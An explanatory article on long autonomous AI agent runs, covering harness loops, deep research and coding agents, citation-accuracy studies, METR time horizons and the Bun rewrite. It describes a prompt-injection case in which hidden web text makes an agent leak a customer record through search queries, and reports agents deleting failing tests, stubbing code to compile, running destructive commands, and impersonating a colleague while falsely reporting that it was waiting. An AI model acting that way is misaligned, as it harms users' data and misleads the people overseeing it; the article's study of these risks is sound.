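# Long autonomous AI agent runs started by a single human request

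## What one request starts

An AI agent run is a stretch of work that a language model carries out with software tools after a single request from a person. Most people know language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, from chat, where a person types a question, the model answers within seconds, and the person reads the answer before typing anything more. A wrong answer usually does no harm until the reader acts on it. In a run, someone asks for a market survey or a software repair, and the model picks a first step, gets the result, and picks the next step. It may take dozens or hundreds of steps before anyone reads its output.

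Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the developer guide to a product that searches the web and writes reports, explains in its discussion of pricing that a research request starts a loop of planning, searching, reading and reasoning, whereas an ordinary chat request produces one output. The agent decides how much searching and reading the question needs, so the customer learns only afterwards how much work went into the report.

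A request is one message or API call (an API lets one program use another) in which a person or a program asks the system for work. A run is everything the system does from accepting the request until it returns control. The companies mostly say "turn", but they define it differently. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of the company's engineers, defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, its coding agent, defines a turn as one model response and the actions it calls for. Yet Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the same product, times turns from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

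### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits. A tool call is one instruction from the model to outside software, such as a web search, a file edit or a shell command (a typed command to the computer's operating system). Bolin and Anthropic describe nearly the same loop for their rival products.

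The harness first assembles the context, the text that the model will read, and puts the user's request last. In Codex, OpenAI's agent, the request follows standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may access, and the name of the current folder.

The model reads all this and produces a message for the user, a tool call, or both. A tool call is at first only text that gives a tool's name and the details filled in. Nothing outside the model has changed yet, so this is the natural place for a check. Anthropic lets developers list tools that may run without asking and tools that may never run, and a "permission mode" helps determine whether a person is asked about the rest. If the harness refuses a call, the run continues. The model receives the refusal in place of the result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

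The checks also have gaps. Codex runs its built-in shell tool in a sandbox, which restricts the tool's access to files and the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover other tools, such as those a user has connected from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

If the call passes, the harness executes it, adds the result to the context and sends the context to the model again. In Codex, each new query repeats the full text of the run so far, so that the server needs no record of earlier queries. The context therefore grows with every pass, but a model can take in only so much text at once. When the context nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. The request that started the run is among the earliest material, so its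 details may be lost. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness inserts afresh every time.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. Control then returns to the user, whether the message announces a result or asks a question. A limit can end the loop sooner. Anthropic's harness accepts caps on the number of passes and on spending. Without either, it runs until the model finishes on its own, which suits a narrow task but can take a long time for an instruction like "improve this codebase". The harness can count the cost of a model response only after the response arrives, so a run can exceed the spending cap by at least the cost of one response.

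### A run in six steps

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a small repair. The request is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should, and auth.ts is one file in a larger project. The run goes as follows:

1. The model calls the shell to run the project's tests. Three fail.
2. It asks for the contents of auth.ts.
3. It asks for the contents of auth.test.ts, the file that holds the tests.
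4. It edits auth.ts.
5. It runs the tests again, and all three pass.
6. It writes a one-sentence report to the user and makes no tool call, so the loop ends.

The user typed one sentence and read one sentence, while the run took five tool calls and four model responses. There were fewer responses than calls because the model requested both files in one response and sent the edit and the second test together in another. A cap of two passes would have ended the run before the edit.

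A run's trajectory, which engineers also call a trace or a transcript, is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model. Reading the two files in this run changed nothing, so the effect that matters is the new text in auth.ts.

An agent's final message is a poor guide to what its run accomplished. In its advice on testing agents, Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. But the traveller has a seat only if the booking database contains a reservation.

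### Background execution

The run in that example was short enough for the user to watch, but longer runs outlast an ordinary connection. Google says its research cycle typically exceeds the time limits on normal API calls, so it requires developers to run the agent in the background.

The client, a program on the user's side, sends the request with background mode switched on. The server immediately returns an identifier and keeps working. The client can then disconnect and check the run's status from time to time by sending the identifier, which programmers call polling. Google's sample program polls every ten seconds and receives "in progress" until the run completes or fails. Google limits research runs to 60 minutes and expects most to finish within 20.

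OpenAI's background mode works in much the same way, with an extra status for requests waiting in a queue. Background execution and the agent loop can each occur without the other. OpenAI's usual example of a background request is for a very long novel about otters in space, which needs no tools, and Google's *Background execution* covers standard models as well as agents.

In every case, background mode separates the work from the connection. A developer can cancel an ordinary OpenAI response by closing the connection, but a background response continues on the server, and stopping it takes a separate cancel call. Microsoft (2026) presents the same behaviour in its own agent software as fault tolerance, which it is for a user who loses signal, but it also means that closing a laptop doesn't stop the work.

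Polling shows little about the work. Google's research agent can send summaries of its intermediate reasoning while it runs, but this setting is off by default. Without it, a client that follows the run live may receive only the final result.

### Three measures of length

*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's survey of the field, identifies at least three uses of "long-running": reasoning that stays coherent over many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an agent with a memory and identity that last beyond any one task. A research or coding run is long in the second sense. It may or may not require much sustained reasoning, and the agent may well forget everything afterwards.

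People measure the length of a run in different units and then compare the results. The simplest unit is clock time. In Anthropic's usage study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. The study acknowledges that clock time is an imperfect measure of how much the user has handed over. A better model finishes the same work sooner, and several agents working in parallel shorten the wait without reducing the work.

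The number of tool calls is closer to what a supervisor would care about. Each call might change something, and a person who wanted to approve every step would have to make a separate decision for each one. But only someone who can see the whole run can count its calls. When Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, it could examine individual calls but could not reliably tell which ones belonged to the same run.

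The third unit is the time a skilled human would need for the task. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, popularised it as the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

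So the horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR says explicitly that it does not mean the length of time agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

People still confuse time horizons with run times because the numbers look alike. METR (2026) cites a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic compared this "nearly 5 hours" with its own figure of 42 minutes to suggest that users give models less autonomy than they can handle. It also acknowledged that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's tests involve no human interaction or real consequences, and its hours measure how long the tasks take humans.

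That admission greatly weakens the comparison. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes. That run would be among the longest in Anthropic's data, even though the agent had no unused capacity. The median of 45 seconds is harder to explain this way, although many requests are presumably small. The figures also date from last winter. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

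A research run that makes a great many searches may also be long in tool calls but fairly short in human hours by METR's standard. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up and work in parallel, and it treats a search for a few facts in ten million words the same way.

A five-hour horizon also does not mean that someone can hand an agent any four-hour task and leave it unsupervised. METR points out that when mistakes have serious consequences and the result is hard to verify, a task may be worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's benchmark is far too small to determine the task length at which an agent reaches 99%.

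### Starting a run and stopping it

The agent could also deal with the failing tests in auth.ts by deleting them, which Osmani calls a "very common failure" of coding agents. It could then truthfully report that no test fails any more. A user who saw only the request and that report could not tell the deletion from a repair, because the difference is in the trajectory. A human started the run in both cases, so knowing that doesn't help the user tell them apart unless someone reviews the trajectory.

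The other difficulty arises when the user does check on a run. They may dislike what it is doing and press stop just after the harness has sent an email or an order. Ending the loop prevents the next tool call, but whether it also halts actions already sent depends partly on the mail server or shop that received them, which may never be notified that the run was cancelled.

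## How a deep research run works

A deep research product takes a question, searches the web for some minutes and returns a long report with links to its sources. Most of these runs only search and read, so pressing stop too late matters less than it would in a run that also takes other actions.

### From question to report

Google's developer guide includes a sample request for research on competition in the electric-car battery market. The report must include a table of the main companies, with the capacity and chemistry of their products, and a section on supply risks. A run on this request could go as follows.

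The model begins with a plan that splits the question into parts, such as the leading manufacturers, their products and the supply of raw materials. Some products let the user edit this plan before the research starts. OpenAI tells developers that in ChatGPT, an intermediate model may ask clarifying questions before it rewrites the request as a more detailed brief, which the research model then works from.

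The model then sends a query to a search engine, which returns a list of pages with short extracts. The model opens a few of these pages. OpenAI's research models have three web actions: searching, opening a page, and looking for a passage within a page.

After the first few pages, the model compares what it has found with what the request requires. If the table still lacks a capacity figure for one manufacturer, the model searches for that figure. The page it finds may mention a company missing from the plan, which leads to another search. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024), Google's announcement of its product, describes the same cycle of searching, finding something interesting and searching again. OpenAI trained its own model for this work with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led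 to success. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model learned this way to plan a search and to backtrack when necessary.

The model decides when it has gathered enough information, unless it reaches a limit first. Some figures will still be missing because nobody has published them. Google advises users to tell the agent in their request to mark such figures as unavailable instead of estimating them, probably because the agent sometimes guesses.

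Finally, the model writes the report and attaches citations to its sentences. By then it may be working from notes and summaries that it or other models made earlier, rather than the original pages. Many of the citation errors described below arise at this stage.

### The products since 2024

Google released Deep Research to paying Gemini subscribers on 11 December 2024. OpenAI released a product of the same name on 2 February 2025, which took 5 to 30 minutes per query and could draw on hundreds of sources. At first only subscribers to its Pro plan could use it, up to 100 times a month. By late April 2025 free users had five queries a month, and people who used up their allowance of the full version got a cheaper, lighter model. In February 2026 OpenAI let users connect outside apps and interrupt the research to redirect it.

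By late 2026 deep research had become a standard feature. *Deep research para executivos* (2026), a guide for managers from the Brazilian magazine Exame, covers the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, and gives the wait as a few minutes to half an hour. The four work in much the same way on the public web but differ in the private material they can reach. With the user's permission, Gemini can search Gmail, Drive and Chat. Claude can use emails, calendars and documents through Google Workspace, and ChatGPT can connect to financial databases and to document stores such as SharePoint.

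### Size, time and cost

The figures below are Google's estimates for the two versions it offers developers, both from April 2026. They come from its guide as of May 2026. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Estimate per task | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | about 80 | up to about 160 |
| Input tokens | about 250,000 | up to about 900,000 |
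| Output tokens | about 60,000 | up to about 80,000 |
| Cost | $1 to $3 | $3 to $7 |

Google warns that these are estimates at preview prices and may change. In June, Google still listed the same two versions. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research 에이전트 사용*, a Korean guide to the company's service for businesses, describes an option to schedule research for off-peak hours at a 50% discount.

The input token count overstates how much the agent reads. Google expects 50% to 70% of those tokens to be cached, and in a loop like this, cached tokens are mostly text that the harness has sent before. If the rest is new, a typical task takes in 75,000 to 125,000 new tokens over 80 searches, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tokens (perhaps a thousand words) per search. At that rate, an agent can read extracts and short articles from many sites, but not many long documents in full.

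Google limits tasks on its general API to 60 minutes, and most finish within 20. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* gives a limit of 120 minutes for the business service. A run that exceeds that limit fails, and Google tells the customer to refine the question and start again. OpenAI tells developers to expect runs to take tens of minutes and lets them cap the number of tool calls, which it describes as their main way to control cost and delay.

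On these figures, a deep research run doesn't usually take many hours or make thousands of calls. Even if the agent opened three pages after every search, a Max run with 160 searches would make 640 calls. In a test by researchers at the accounting firm PwC, described below, their own research agent made between 73 and 211 tool calls with leading models. However, the companies chose these limits, and a developer who builds a research agent on a different harness can set others or none.

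### What read-only access prevents

OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page as it stood in November 2026, states that deep research uses the read actions of connected apps, which fetch information, but not their write actions, which make changes. A run can therefore read a contract in the user's Google Drive, but it cannot edit or delete the contract or email it through a connected account. If the user interrupts the run, there should be no orders to cancel or files to restore.

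Developers who use OpenAI's research models face a similar restriction. They can attach private data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, but only from servers with two particular tools, one that searches a collection and one that fetches a document from it. Developers must also set human approval for these tools to "never". OpenAI reasons that both tools are read-only, so a review would add less. With other models, the same API requires approval for every MCP call by default.

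A run that only reads can still leak data, because each search query sends whatever the model puts in it to an outside service. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a company that builds an agent to read customer records through an MCP server and search the web for background on each customer. An attacker sets up a page that ranks well in the search results and contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and include the customer's full record in its next search. If the model complies, the search query sends the customer's name and email address outside the company. This doesn't break the read-only rule, because the agent hasn't changed anything in the customer database.

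Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI says its models have several layers of defence but that no automated filter catches every case. The instructions can come from a web page or from a malicious MCP server, which could respond to a search with no results and an instruction to try again with all the customer's details in the query.

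So OpenAI's reason for switching off approval is weaker than it looks. A person who saw the query in the example would probably have noticed that it contained a customer's record. But few people would read 80 queries carefully, and OpenAI's other suggestions seem more practical. It recommends splitting the work into two runs, the first with access to the web but not to private data, and the second with access to private data but not to the web. Hostile text from the first run may carry over into the second, but the second run can't send data out through a web search.

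A leak can also happen after the run ends, if the report includes a link that contains private data. Opening the link sends that data to the attacker, so OpenAI advises developers to screen links before anyone follows them. ChatGPT users have fewer settings. They can confine a run to websites they list, which keeps most hostile pages out. But deep research can use eligible connected apps automatically, so someone who connected a document store months ago may not realise that today's run can search it.

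Google leaves it more to the developer to decide whether a deep research run can change things or only read them. Its API also accepts remote MCP servers, and the developer can supply login credentials for them. According to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, the agent accepts any tool definition, so it can do more than search the web. One of Google's examples connects a "Deployment Tracker" and asks for the status of the customer's latest server deployment. Google's guide contains no general read-only rule, so if the tracker also had a tool for reversing a deployment, the documented settings would not rule out its use. The developer can prevent this by using an optional list of tools the agent may call, or by supplying read-only credentials.

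The read-only rule also doesn't prevent errors in the report. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a court in New York sanctioned a lawyer who had filed a brief with case citations invented by ChatGPT. That was ordinary chat, but it shows how a system that only produces text can do harm when someone uses that text. When OpenAI launched deep research, it acknowledged that the product sometimes invented facts, might not distinguish authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey its uncertainty, but expected it to improve quickly.

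### What a reader can check

A finished ChatGPT report comes with a list of the sources used and an activity history. OpenAI's API returns more detail, including the searches, the pages opened and the code the model ran. Google's API also returns citations, but it includes summaries of the agent's reasoning only if the developer turns them on before the run.

A reader can check a cited claim, such as a capacity figure in the battery table, by opening the cited page and looking for it. Checking citations does not help the reader notice that the report left out a manufacturer, since every citation could be correct. The activity history might show that no query mentioned the company, but only a reader who already knew of the company would think to look.

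Poor judgement is also hard to spot by checking citations. If the model relies on a rumour and cites the page where it found it, the citation passes the check because the page does contain the claim. The record of the run shows which pages the model opened, but it may show little about why the model relied on one and not another.

### How often the citations hold up

Three studies from 2026 tested the citations in the reports. All three started from the reports' links or sentences, so none measured what the reports had missed.

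Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested only whether the links worked. They tried every link in reports that commercial systems had already written for a benchmark of 100 research questions. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy. In reports from OpenAI's deep research, 10.1% of the links were dead, including 3.5% that were counted as invented. For Google's deep research, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%.

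Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative. I am less sure that this is true of the share of invented links, because a real page that the archive never copied also counts as invented. The systems are also from 2025, and dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models with web search a link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

A link can work even if the page doesn't support the claim, and checking that takes time. Google's reports averaged 113 links per question. Checking them all at two minutes each would take a reader nearly four hours, much of the time the report was supposed to save.

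In *Cited but Not Verified*, the PwC study, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of checking. They ran 14 models in their own research agent and had another model judge whether each cited page supported the sentence attached to it. Among the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

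These scores are probably somewhat harsh. The judge marked uncertain cases as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, even though it may have applied only to the last one. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but 130 questions can't produce success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7%, while 30 can. Even so, the gap between how often cited pages were on the right topic and how often they supported the claim is too wide to dismiss.

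Their second experiment is more relevant to long runs. They gave two models limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls and scored the citations at each limit. For GPT-5.4, the share of supported claims fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who opened a few without reading them closely would not have noticed the decline.

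OpenAI's launch announcement seems to contradict this finding, since OpenAI reported that its model passed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. Both findings may be right, because a longer search can find an answer that a shorter one misses, while the model gets worse at matching claims to their sources. The user then gets a better answer but worse references, which is a problem because the product offers those references as the way to check the answer.

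In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied where the references go wrong in three open-source research systems, using 20 questions. Each system divides the work among several agents. For each faulty sentence, the researchers worked backwards through the run, comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report.

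About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not fully support. In the rest, the material supported the claim, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the claim relied on notes that had no citation. So in AI-Q, a failed citation more often meant a lost reference than an invented fact, though a reader who opens the link and finds no support for the claim can't tell which happened. This pattern doesn't hold for every system, since one built on a smaller model invented claims at every stage.

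Merging sources seems to be the hard part. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, with errors in as few as 0.9% of sentences in one system. When an AI-Q agent summarised all the results of a search together, 62% of its sentences contained errors. These percentages are rough, because the automatic method used to produce them agreed with human reviewers on only 76% of the 50 sentences both judged. Hirsch and colleagues then tried telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and giving it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

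## How a background coding run works and how long it lasts

A coding agent works in the same loop as a research agent, but it also edits files and runs programs. In a background run, a developer describes a task and leaves, and the agent later returns a proposed change. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both work this way.

### From repository to pull request

Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong sales tax, and a developer asks an agent to fix the problem. The harness first copies the repository (the folder that holds the project's files and their change history) into a sandbox, which is often a temporary machine separate from the company's other systems.

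The agent searches the copy for the code that calculates tax and runs the existing tests. It may then write a new test that reproduces the wrong charge, edit the code until that test passes, and run all the other tests to see whether the edit broke anything. The tests give the model evidence about its work that doesn't depend on its judgement. A research agent has no comparable check, because no program can test whether its paragraph on battery supplies is wrong.

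File contents and test output soon fill the context, so the harness may have to compact it several times during a long coding run. Any of the summaries could drop an instruction, such as one to leave the tax on past orders alone, so rules that apply to the whole run belong in a file. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Before the translation began, he had Claude write the rules for it into two files that every later agent could consult.

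Once the tests pass, the agent usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version of the code. The pull request shows which lines the agent added and removed. Many projects then run the tests again on a separate server, and a colleague reads the changes. The shop keeps charging the wrong tax until someone merges the pull request and puts the new version online, so people have a chance to stop a bad change before it takes effect.

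A fix can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge. The SWE-bench benchmark gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and uses tests to judge their fixes. Many of the fixes that pass would not be merged, according to the title of a note linked in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

### What the code can reach

The agent runs the project's code and sometimes code it has just downloaded. The harm this can do depends largely on the sandbox's network access and the credentials inside it, such as passwords and access keys.

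With no network access and no credentials, a run can normally ruin only the copy, which the developer can throw away. With network access, the agent can download libraries the project needs, but a malicious library could send the company's code to an outsider. Adding credentials can allow more damage. If the sandbox has network access and the password to the shop's live database, a test that empties the customer table will delete real customers' records. Reviewing the pull request can't prevent this, because the deletion happens while the agent is still testing.

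Agents can cause trouble even inside their own workspace, as they did in Sumner's project. He had many of them working in one folder, and about two minutes into the main stage, one ran a command that sets aside all unsaved work there. Another agent restored the work, but then an agent ran a command that permanently discards unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude add an instruction never to use these commands.

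An instruction like that works only if the model follows it. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, and for these Sumner decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He used an operating system feature to cap memory and processor use regardless of what the model does. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, presumably because the caps did not cover the disk.

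### How much work follows one prompt

Most coding runs are much smaller than Sumner's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, though some led to more than 100. A typical session therefore had roughly 40 actions.

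People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In sessions where Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do, it still took only about 16 actions per prompt.

A prompt from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from the transcript, partly by how precisely the user gave directions. However, experts may also bring different tasks. When Anthropic compared similar users doing similar work, each step up the scale added only 9% more actions, or about 40% from bottom to top. So expertise seems to increase the number of actions, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests.

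Anthropic's study left out non-interactive use, which the company calls a substantial share of activity. The excluded use probably includes many background runs, so the study is better evidence about people who stay with the agent while it works than about people who leave it running.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, a report by Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells data on software teams, describes how long Claude Code turns lasted at the company's customers. The median was one minute, which is also the shortest time the report's formula can produce. The 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes, more than twice the 42 minutes in Anthropic's earlier usage study. The two studies covered different groups of users, and Jellyfish's figures include idle time.

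Idle time seems to explain some of the longest turns. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output.

### The time horizon and its ceiling

Jellyfish also confused human working time with agent running time, a mistake METR warns against. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people, doubles every seven months. From this, Jellyfish predicted that agents would be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. But if an agent with a 16-hour horizon works five times as fast as a person, its run on a 16-hour task would last a little over three hours.

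An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose run has failed therefore can't count on a second attempt succeeding.

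METR also assumes a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "16-hour" task much sooner.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the latest figure here within the range METR considers reliable. In May METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", the upper limit of that range.

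To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The ceiling exists because its suite contains relatively few of them, as METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January. Estimates were imprecise even below the ceiling. A METR staff member wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

In October, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questioned whether equal growth in the horizon means equal progress. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than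 moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published new results on 20 November. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

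A coding agent can run the tests and try again, but an agent that designs an evaluation has no automatic way to find out whether anyone will want it. This is a good reason not to apply a time horizon measured on coding tasks to other work.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of coding-agent time for every workday of human labour. The figure is self-reported, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours of agent time. That total could come from three agents working just over eight hours each or from a hundred 15-minute runs, so we can't infer from it how long any one run lasted.

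OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group had needed at least one human intervention, so most of them were not completed from the initial request alone.

OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the new figures for work completed without human intervention:

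| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a large improvement, although about two thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed help. Some work that looked finished also contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the rise may not come from better agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for inference systems, which run finished models. If researchers delegated more monitoring and less inference coding, the average success rate would rise even with the same model.

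Infobae also reports that agents did the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, or nearly two agents working round the clock for each person. At peak times, two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once, too many for one person to follow step by step.

Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overestimates the length of tasks AI can handle in real research. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while METR's measurements had reached at least 16 hours by May.

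However, the two sets of figures measure different things. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, while OpenAI's researchers hand over whatever they are working on and may leave out much of the background. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when the scoring covers the whole result instead of only what a program can check. Naam is right that people shouldn't rely on METR's number when deciding what to delegate, but "wrong" seems too strong because METR never offered it for that purpose.

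### The Bun port

The translation of Bun is one of the longest agent coding projects described in detail. The figures come from Sumner, Bun's creator, who works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language, not counting comments. Sumner was tired of fixing crashes and memory leaks one at a time and wanted to move to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors before the program can run. He estimated that the port would take a small team of engineers a full year. With Claude, it took 11 days in May 2026.

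Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. He says he did not just tell Claude to rewrite Bun and hope for the best, so it would be inaccurate to describe the project as one request followed by 11 days of autonomous work.

Over the 11 days he used about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop that assigned work to many instances of Claude. Typically one instance made a change, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, without the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At times 64 instances worked at once.

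The agents wrote the new code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, although the newsletter gives the number as 1,600. By the newsletter's account, fixing them took around 12 hours.

The agents' instruction during that stage was to get the code to compile, so they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to explain their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within a few hours.

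The next step was to run Bun's own tests. Two days after the first full attempt on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. A day and a half later, all the tests passed on Linux.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he generally had Claude change the workflow that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. He could hardly have checked every line, because the final pull request added more than a million, which would take about 11 days to read at one line per second without sleep.

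He based his confidence in the result largely on the reviews by other instances of Claude and on a test suite with about a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, which neither the old nor the new version was written in, so he could run the same tests on both. Bun is an unusually favourable case because the agents had a working program to copy and an extensive way to check the copy, while a team that asks for a new product has neither.

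Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and that hardly anyone noticed a change, apart from a slightly faster start on Linux. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than any public release at the time. This supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version, but it is little help in judging how reliable the code will be over time.

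The 11 days therefore span a whole project with many prompts. If the 50 workflows had run back to back, they would have averaged a little over five hours each, though some may have overlapped. The translation stage, which took about two days, comes closest to a very long run from a single request. But Sumner had to step in after two minutes to stop the agents from interfering with one another's work, and again later to split the job into four parts because it was going too slowly.

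## What it guarantees that a human made the request

Sumner started the translation stage of the Bun port himself, but it stayed on course because he kept watching and stepped in. His request did not guarantee that supervision, since he could have typed it and gone to bed.

### Initiation, authorization and review

Initiation is starting a run, and authorization is permission for a particular action or class of actions. Review means that someone who can change the outcome examines what the system proposes, is doing or has done. In a chat, one person usually does all three within about a minute, so there is little need to tell them apart. In longer runs, any of them can happen without the others.

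*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone had started the run, but the task did not permit changes to user accounts, and nobody intervened during its 22 minutes.

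A person can also authorize an agent's actions without starting the run. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved instructions that Claude Code carries out in response to a trigger, such as a time of day, a call from another program or an event on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Suppose a developer sets up a routine to comment on every new pull request. When a colleague opens one on Tuesday, a run starts and posts comments under the developer's name, with no approval prompts. The developer authorized the comments in advance but did not start Tuesday's run. The colleague may not know the routine exists, and nobody reads the comments before they appear.

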